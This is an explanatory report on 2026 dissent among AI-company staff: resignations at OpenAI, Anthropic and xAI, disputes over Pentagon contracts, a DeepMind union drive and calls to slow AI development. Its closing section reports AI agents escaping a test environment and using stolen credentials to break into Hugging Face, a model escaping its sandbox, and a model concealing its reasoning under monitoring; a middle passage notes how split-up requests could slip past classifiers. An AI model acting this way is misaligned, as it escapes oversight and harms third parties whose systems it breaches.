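Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February and published a two-page letter with footnotes and a poem. He had joined in 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since its creation in early 2025. His work included studying why chatbots flatter people and developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

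Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises as well as from AI and biological weapons. He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and mentioned pressure to set aside what matters most. He did not accuse the company of releasing a dangerous model, breaking a safety commitment or suppressing research. He also praised Anthropic at some length, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* noted. After leaving the company, he planned to study poetry.

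Some journalists overstated Sharma's role or went further than his letter did. Business Today (2026) called him Anthropic's "head of AI safety" in its headline, but Anthropic told CNN that he led neither safety nor its wider safeguards work. MediaPost's *Anthropic, xAI Execs Disconnect From AI Ethical Concerns To Face Reality* reported that he had pointed to a gap between Anthropic's public position on safety and its internal practices. His remark about values can be read that way, but he gave no example of such a gap.

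He made no specific complaint for Anthropic to answer or fix. His letter attracted a lot of attention, but as voice it was much weaker than Hitzig's essay, in which she identified a policy, explained how it might go wrong and proposed replacements.

### The founders leave xAI

Tony Wu, who led xAI's work on reasoning, announced his departure on 9 February. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, followed the next day. Six of the company's 12 founders had left, five of them within a year. Both men wrote friendly farewells. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain close "as a friend of the team", Fortune (2026) reported.

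Former employees gave The Verge a harsher account. One said many staff had become disillusioned with the sexual content produced by xAI's chatbot, Grok, and with its lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Both spoke anonymously, but their claims were more credible because Grok had let users generate sexual images of women and children without their consent for weeks before xAI intervened.

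A former employee quoted by Futurism also complained that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had never achieved a clear advance over OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone could leave for that reason without caring much about safeguards. xAI had also just merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in a deal valuing the combined business at $1.25 trillion, and eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* predicted that more founders would cash in their stock options.

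Musk said he had reorganised xAI to work faster, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", and that there were "very few regretted departures". According to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), he told employees at a staff meeting that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and divided the company into four areas, covering Grok, coding, video and a project to build software with AI agents. In these remarks, Musk explained some of the departures but did not address the former employees' claims about safety.

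By mid-March only two of xAI's 12 founders remained, according to *Elon Musk Restructures xAI Amid Key Departures and Upcoming IPO* (Miller, 2026). Musk was rebuilding the company, had hired two people from the coding company Cursor, and was searching old job applications for promising candidates. He apologised to people xAI had turned down, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Was there a safety exodus?

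The cases looked more alike because journalists reported them together. OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister about a month before journalists reported it, and had closed the Mission Alignment team before Platformer heard of it. Only the resignations of Hitzig, Sharma, Wu, Ba and some less prominent xAI staff happened around the time of the coverage.

| Case | Did the person cite safety? | Other explanations |
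|---|---|---|
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Yes, the risk that ads would lead to manipulation | Her objection was also to business strategy |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | She did not resign | OpenAI alleged discrimination, which she denied |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | No | A reorganisation in which members changed teams |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Only in general terms | He wanted a different kind of life and work |
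| Wu and Ba, xAI | No | Musk's restructuring, or plans of their own |
| Anonymous former staff, xAI | Yes | Frustration with slow technical progress |

Only Hitzig's resignation, among those named, was clearly over a danger to users from a specific company decision. That is a different safety problem from the loss of control over advanced AI that worried the Superalignment researchers. No one in the table cited pay, although people rarely do in a public farewell. Some of those who left xAI mentioned new ventures, according to DevStyleR.

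Calling this an exodus also requires knowing how many people would normally leave. CNN noted that Silicon Valley has high turnover but gave no rate. As an invented example, if three companies employed 300 safety staff in total and 15% left each year, they would lose 45 people a year, or nearly four a month, without any crisis. Two or three well-known departures in a few weeks would then be unremarkable, particularly if the companies were hiring far more researchers than they lost. A reliable comparison would need the size of each safety team, the number who left and the same figures for other technical teams. If safety staff left at twice the rate of their colleagues, that would be a warning sign even without any resignation letters.

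So many of xAI's founders left that the losses stand out even without such data. At the same invented rate of 15%, fewer than two of the 11 founders still there in early 2025 would have left over the following year, but five did. Several more left within another month. Some of them may have shared the anonymous employees' worries about safety, but the founders ran many parts of the company, and Musk seems, from his own account, to have pushed some people out.

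## Military contracts at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, 2024 to 2026

The people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early February 2026 acted separately. At the end of that month, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse the same demands from the American military. The signatories were in a weaker position than the Google staff who had opposed Project Maven in 2018, because their employers were now competing for defence contracts and Google had withdrawn its promise not to build weapons.

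### DeepMind, Google's pledge and Microsoft, 2024 to 2025

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that Google would not use the lab's technology for military purposes or surveillance. In May 2024, about 200 employees, roughly 5% of DeepMind, signed an internal letter objecting to Google's military customers. Time magazine revealed the letter that August. Much of the concern was about Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. Google had said that the contract was not aimed at sensitive military work.

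The signers asked DeepMind's leaders to find out whether armed forces and weapons makers were using its technology through Google's cloud, to cut off any that were, and to create a body to prevent such use in future. Several employees told Time they had received no meaningful reply.

In February 2025, nine months after the letter, Google deleted the passage in its AI Principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance violating international norms. The new version promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but named no uses that Google would refuse. Hassabis, who had helped to obtain the 2014 promise, co-wrote the post announcing the change. The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as The Next Web noted. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should support national security.

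Microsoft's staff partly succeeded that year, although journalists probably deserve more of the credit. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, had been demanding that Microsoft end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Members interrupted company events, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft products to harm people in Gaza.

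On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a new review within days. Protesters camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company dismissed more employees. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, and thanked the newspaper.

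Staff had made their demand long before Microsoft acted, and the company met only a small part of it, keeping its other Israeli military contracts. Smith credited the newspaper, not the protesters. The order of events supports him, since months of protest had not changed the company's position, while one detailed report led to a review in just over a week. But the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Employees may therefore have had more influence by supplying evidence than by protesting.

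### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model that the American military integrated into its most sensitive work. In early 2026, Anthropic and the military were negotiating a revised contract. Anthropic wanted it to prohibit the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, meaning systems that can decide to strike a target without direct human oversight, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

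The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for anything the law permits. Officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for the rapid deployment of autonomous weapons. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that they objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. They also worried that Anthropic might question a use of its technology at a critical moment, but Anthropic denied that it would.

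The dispute had practical stakes even if nobody intended to cross these lines, because American law is unclear about some kinds of surveillance. For example, companies sell location records collected from phones, and an agency that would need a warrant to get such records from a phone company may be able to buy them instead. If an intelligence agency bought the location records of a million people and asked Claude to list everyone who had attended a series of protests, the Pentagon's terms would allow this unless a law forbade it, while Anthropic's would not. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) cited a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic's insistence on preventing this kind of analysis was one of the main obstacles to an agreement.

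On Thursday 26 February Amodei refused to give way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, called him a "liar" with a "God complex". On Friday the administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and said it was labelling the company a "supply-chain risk". The government had created the label to stop adversaries sabotaging military systems, and had previously applied it only to foreign companies. The administration also told defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March and was still challenging the designation in May.

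Anthropic's leaders set these limits without any known pressure from a staff campaign. The case is still relevant to staff influence because Anthropic's founders were once dissenting employees at OpenAI. Amodei could now refuse a contract, but he could not stop OpenAI from taking one.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing a public letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reports that the organisers said they had no connection to any AI company or political group and had verified the signatures. Signers could withhold their names from the public.

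The number of signatures grew quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | More than 160 | More than 40 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 |
| Total reported in April | About 800 | About 100 |

The first count comes from Axios, the second from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the last from The Next Web. In between, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported just over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google.

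The signers were a small share of each workforce. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, so the 800 Google signers were about 0.4% of its staff. OpenAI's workforce was estimated at fewer than 10,000, which would make its 100 signers at least 1%. By comparison, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. But many Google employees do not work on AI, and the signers included people who built the models the Pentagon wanted. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on the company's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean had already supported Anthropic's position.

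The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy they argued "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Sharing their positions was a sensible response. If Google and OpenAI both refused, the Pentagon would have few good alternatives to Claude, whereas a company that refused alone might lose its contracts to the other. Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but officials did not consider Grok a full replacement. The plan was weak because employees could reveal only their own positions and could not commit their executives to anything.

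That evening Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that seemed to give the signers what they wanted. He wrote that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these its "main red lines". He added that he still hoped to make a deal for classified work. OpenAI made one the next day, hours after the administration announced its action against Anthropic.

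Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind continued to support Anthropic in March, when more than 30 of them, including Dean, filed an amicus brief within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity. Employees rarely tell a court that the government should not punish their employer's competitor, and Dean's signature in particular made the brief hard to dismiss as the work of junior activists.

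OpenAI also lost Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work since November 2024 and resigned over the contract. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She criticised how OpenAI had reached its decision but did not rule out military work altogether. Altman had already admitted that OpenAI rushed the deal, which matched part of her criticism.

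### What OpenAI signed and what it changed

The published part of OpenAI's first contract began by allowing the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to "use the AI System for all lawful purposes". It then cited existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected, but said it could enforce the same limits by other means.

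OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would run its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and would use software called classifiers to detect and block forbidden requests. Its personnel would also monitor how the military used the models. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that these measures gave better protection than a usage policy. She said Anthropic had relied mainly on contract terms because its existing classified models had reduced safeguards.

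Technical controls can enforce rules that a supplier cannot otherwise police, but they work less well when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary office work. A classifier might block a request to track a named protester but allow a series of requests, made for the same purpose, to clean up a spreadsheet, match two lists and sort the result by location. Running a model in the cloud keeps it off a drone's onboard computer, but it could still recommend targets from a data centre.

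Critics inside OpenAI noticed the contract's wording at once. Leo Gao, who worked on alignment, wrote publicly that the company had agreed to use for all lawful purposes and then added "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views that he did not think "this deal was worth it".

OpenAI's executives gave different accounts of the agreement they had signed. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who worked on safety, as saying that it did not permit the analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Mulligan pointed to a ban on mass domestic surveillance but conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

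On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI said it had agreed additional language with the Pentagon.

| Subject | First version | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No announced change |
| Domestic surveillance | Limited by references to existing law | Models not to be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
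| Personal data bought from companies | No explicit rule in the published text | The surveillance ban covers it |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | No exclusion in the published text | They need a separate agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | References to existing law and department policy | No announced change |

This was a real improvement on the issue of surveillance because it directly addressed purchased location records, an example that had been central to Anthropic's negotiations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called it "a significant improvement" but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

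He had earlier noted that the Pentagon could change its weapons policies, and that the published wording did not require it to keep the current ones. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for dispute, because an agency that picked up Americans' messages while collecting data on foreigners might say it had not intended to monitor Americans. OpenAI said that government rules prevented it from publishing the whole contract, so outsiders could not check whether other clauses closed these gaps or created new ones. Some of its staff wanted independent lawyers to read the contract and report back to them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

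### Why OpenAI amended the contract

Pressure from staff is one of at least three plausible reasons for the amendment. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" had asked for limits before OpenAI made its deal, and the amendment moved towards one of their two demands. OpenAI's leaders clearly cared what employees thought. Kahn thought some of their public defence of the deal over the weekend was meant to calm staff, and Altman explained the amendment to employees in an internal memo, saying that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

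Customers were another reason. Campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store for the first time. Nobody has published figures on how many people switched because of the contract, but OpenAI's leaders could see a rival gaining users from their decision the same weekend.

Most of the detailed criticism came from outsiders. Lawyers and journalists questioned why the contract did not define mass surveillance and asked about purchased data, and the amendment addressed these concerns almost point by point. The Intercept (2026) linked the amendment to widespread criticism of the contract's vagueness. Axios also attributed it to a "widespread backlash", without distinguishing employees from other critics.

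Altman approached Michael about changing the agreement, so OpenAI seems to have initiated the change. The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree, since it had just thrown out its main supplier of AI for classified work and would have been embarrassed to lose the replacement within a week.

Staff pressure probably contributed to the amendment, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary. Employees, customers and lawyers all wanted roughly the same thing on the same weekend, and no document yet shows which group had the most influence. OpenAI fixed only what it could with a few sentences the Pentagon would accept, and it kept the contract that its critics had opposed.

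### Google signs the day after its staff object

Google had more time to decide. It was already supplying the military with AI for unclassified work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform powered by Gemini, for all its personnel. In March 2026 Google added eight ready-made AI agents for tasks such as summarising meetings and preparing budgets. By then, Google and the Pentagon were already discussing classified work.

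On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified military AI contract. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About two-thirds gave their names, and the rest stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

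These employees went further than the February signers and asked Google to reject all classified work for the time being. Google had reportedly proposed wording that would bar domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but the employees thought such terms would be impossible to enforce. Classified networks are often air-gapped from the public internet, so Google could not see what users typed or what they did with the answers. Pentagon policy also prevented outside companies from imposing controls on the Pentagon's AI systems.

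The next day Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics said the terms set few enforceable limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google had argued for such work in general in February 2025, saying that democratic countries and the companies that share their values should work together on national security. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said managers had mostly told worried staff to trust them to negotiate good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she added.

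The letter came too late to have much chance, since Google was at the end of a long negotiation. But Google's leaders had known since February that hundreds of employees, including senior AI researchers, wanted firm limits. They decided to go ahead anyway, so staff clearly failed to influence the main question. Employees may have strengthened the limits Google proposed earlier in the talks, but no public document shows that they did.

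Several things had changed since 2018, when Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. That contract had been worth $15 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group. Google could not expect to win most of that, but refusing the Pentagon's terms would have risked its place in a much larger market. Its competitors had also stopped hesitating, and by early May OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms. The government's treatment of Anthropic had also shown Google that officials might do more than take their business elsewhere if a company refused.

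The form of the demands also helps explain why OpenAI conceded something and Google did not. OpenAI's critics could point to missing clauses in a published text, and the company could add them without giving up the contract. Google's staff wanted it to refuse classified work entirely. They believed that written limits would not work on an air-gapped network, so extra clauses could not satisfy them and Google had no obvious compromise to offer. OpenAI was also more exposed to a consumer boycott, because ChatGPT was its main product and its closest competitor had just refused the same deal.

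### Should employees decide how the military uses AI?

The case against staff influence is stronger for military contracts than for most disputes at AI companies, because voters can remove a government and Congress and the courts can restrain it, while nobody elects Google's engineers or OpenAI's directors. Altman said he was surprised by how many of OpenAI's critics trusted unelected executives more than public officials, and wrote that he feared AI companies behaving as though they were more powerful than the government. Nadella had made a similar argument in 2019 about Microsoft's headsets for the Army.

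A commander needs to know that a system will work in an emergency, and cannot stop to negotiate with a supplier whose employees disapprove of the operation. Staff at AI companies are not representative of the public either. Many DeepMind employees are not American and do not live in the United States, so it is fair to ask why they should determine American defence policy.

This argument works well against a company that sells the military a product and then tries to supervise military operations, but less well against one that declines to sell. Anthropic did not prevent the government from carrying out any policy, and the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. A democratic government normally buys what it needs from willing suppliers, and it can ask the legislature for stronger powers if no supplier is willing. According to the February letter, officials had considered using one such power,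 the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic.

A use of AI can also be lawful without elected representatives having approved it. Legislators have not clearly settled whether agencies may use AI to analyse Americans' purchased location data, so permission to do anything lawful may leave the decision to officials working in secret, whom the public cannot easily hold to account. Altman himself said he would be "terrified" if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

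The democratic case is therefore a good reason for employees not to claim a veto over military operations, but a much weaker reason for them to keep quiet or do work they think is wrong. DeepMind's staff in London based one of their main demands on this distinction.

### The DeepMind union

A week after Google signed its contract, employees at DeepMind's London office announced that they were trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. In a vote of DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), 98% supported the attempt. The vote left out the rest of the roughly 1,000 people the union wanted to represent, so it is weak evidence of what the whole office thought.

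They wanted Google AI out of the hands of the American and Israeli militaries. Their specific demands were:

- Google should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it deleted in 2025.
- It should create an independent ethics oversight body.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The campaigners also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct power but had succeeded by making controversial projects too costly to continue. Current and former employees said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018. A union could make it harder for Google to wait for a protest to fade.

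The CWU and a second union, Unite, gave Google ten working days to recognise them voluntarily or agree to mediation. On 19 May DeepMind's managers rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. Reuters reported that if the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

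The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), published in November 2025, covers an earlier application by the same two unions at Google UK. In May 2026 Google said it still had no recognised union there or at DeepMind.

The legal route is seriously limited for this campaign because, when the committee orders recognition, British law normally requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. DeepMind's spokesperson listed those three subjects when declining the request in May, according to *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026). By December the company was arguing that staff could not use collective bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they worked on, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Google seems to have the stronger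 legal argument. Strike law may be another obstacle, because it protects industrial action mainly over workers' own jobs and conditions. Employees could more easily present a right to refuse assignments as a condition of employment than a demand to cancel a Pentagon contract.

A recognised union could still press for an informal agreement on military work. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and many were already leaving. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that their owners "cannot afford strikes", although she did not think a strike was close.

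Liguori left before the campaign reached a vote. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In October she resigned and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". She no longer believed that the technology would benefit society overall, and she objected to how militaries were already using AI, not to the possibility that it would one day escape human control.

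She also published DeepMind's employment contract, which contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. According to Steinhorn, the company is looking to amend the clause in existing contracts as a result. Steinhorn's sources are Liguori and anonymous union supporters, and DeepMind has not announced the change. If it happens, it will resemble OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in 2024.

In November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). In early December about 1,200 DeepMind employees were expecting a ballot on union recognition soon. The unions need more votes in favour than against, and organisers hope that more than half the office will vote.

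## Calls to slow AI development, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, staff at some of the companies where employees had opposed military contracts raised the broader question of whether anyone should be making AI more capable at the current speed. Several of their executives said publicly that they shared the worry. This makes staff influence harder to detect than it was at Google in 2018, because executives who already wanted to slow down would not have needed persuading.

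A security failure had made the question urgent. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's announcement and a similar one from Anthropic came about a week apart, and both companies paused some of their tests, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

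Politicians reacted quickly. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore already had strong reasons to be more careful before any of the staff protests described below took place.

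### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, which soon rose to 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Capabilities might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control them. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, because its competitors would gain.

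The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". For example, governments would need a way to check that a foreign laboratory had stopped training a model. The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and did not ask anyone to pause.

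Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior managers at Google. Some well-known dissenters signed too, including Leo Gao, who had attacked OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

A list like this looks more like company policy than staff pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The signers also asked nothing of their employers, so managers had no demand to grant or refuse, and that alone means the statement fails the first question in the test of influence.

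The companies lost little by making the request. A limit that applied to everyone would leave the leading companies ahead, and no company had to give up anything until governments had built the tools. Executives also had a legal reason to involve the government, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to limit what they produce.

The statement may still have helped staff. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February had also not known where others stood, but their executives had not signed with them.

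The broad wording let people with different aims sign the same text. Gao added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which went well beyond asking for the option to slow down. The 1,171 signatures are good evidence that many researchers and some executives took the risk seriously, but they do not show how many wanted a slowdown that summer.

### Coxon leaves Anthropic

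OpenAI slowed down before the year's most widely read resignation. In mid-August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to Harrison Dupré (2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*), the company cited concerns about security and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend.

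OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September despite the slowdown. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), the company disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when aware of monitoring.

Five days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

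According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build these AI systems.

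Coxon's warning was more credible because he lost all his Anthropic shares by leaving. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which countered the suspicion that frightening predictions about AI are a form of advertising.

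He did keep his equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if talk of all-powerful AI attracts investors. But he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, and strict limits on AI would probably make its shares less valuable. His finances are therefore a reason to think he was sincere, though they don't show whether he was right.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip some oversight. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at the company justify pressing ahead. Like Hitzig's objection to ChatGPT's advertising, his concern was a prediction about incentives, but it was less specific than hers because she had proposed changes that OpenAI could have made.

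The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. This estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases. His statement that Anthropic lacks a plan is more useful evidence, since he runs some of the work that would produce one.

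Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, gave a similar warning. Hubinger, who had publicly agreed with a departing critic, was still the company's alignment lead in November.

### Amodei's case for continuing

A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Another critic, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, accepted that AI carries risks but wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" laws that would let the industry flourish.

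In November, Amodei answered the idea that companies should stop more fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed the size of the risk depended on how carefully companies worked. He also returned to his idea of a "race to the top" on safety.

He gave an example of how employees contribute to this. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies take much more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Chief executives rarely describe so directly how researchers' preferences affect companies that want to hire them. But he did not name the practices or the companies, and the account makes Anthropic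 look good.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs, without really arguing for it. Coxon and Amodei disagree most on this same point. Amodei expects careful companies to influence the race, whereas Coxon expects the race to make them less careful. Recruits might well persuade a company to adopt a safety practice that takes little time or money, but not to fall six months behind.

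### What followed in Congress and at the companies

Lawmakers responded more broadly to Coxon than to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill requiring developers to build in a kill switch that a person could operate.

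Work on the bill with the most powerful backers began before Coxon's warning. Senator Ted Cruz said that week that he was working on legislation about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon's warning may have made the bill more urgent, but it did not change the House timetable. Republican leaders scheduled a narrow bill on data centres, and members had four days left in session before the November election.

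New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, asked former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at a hearing on 5 October with representatives of large AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that councillors were considering a package of AI safety bills.

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. By 11 September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might try to agree a voluntary slowdown with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui listed resignations and viral warnings among the causes, along with the incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers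 to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so a pause in training may have been less costly than usual.

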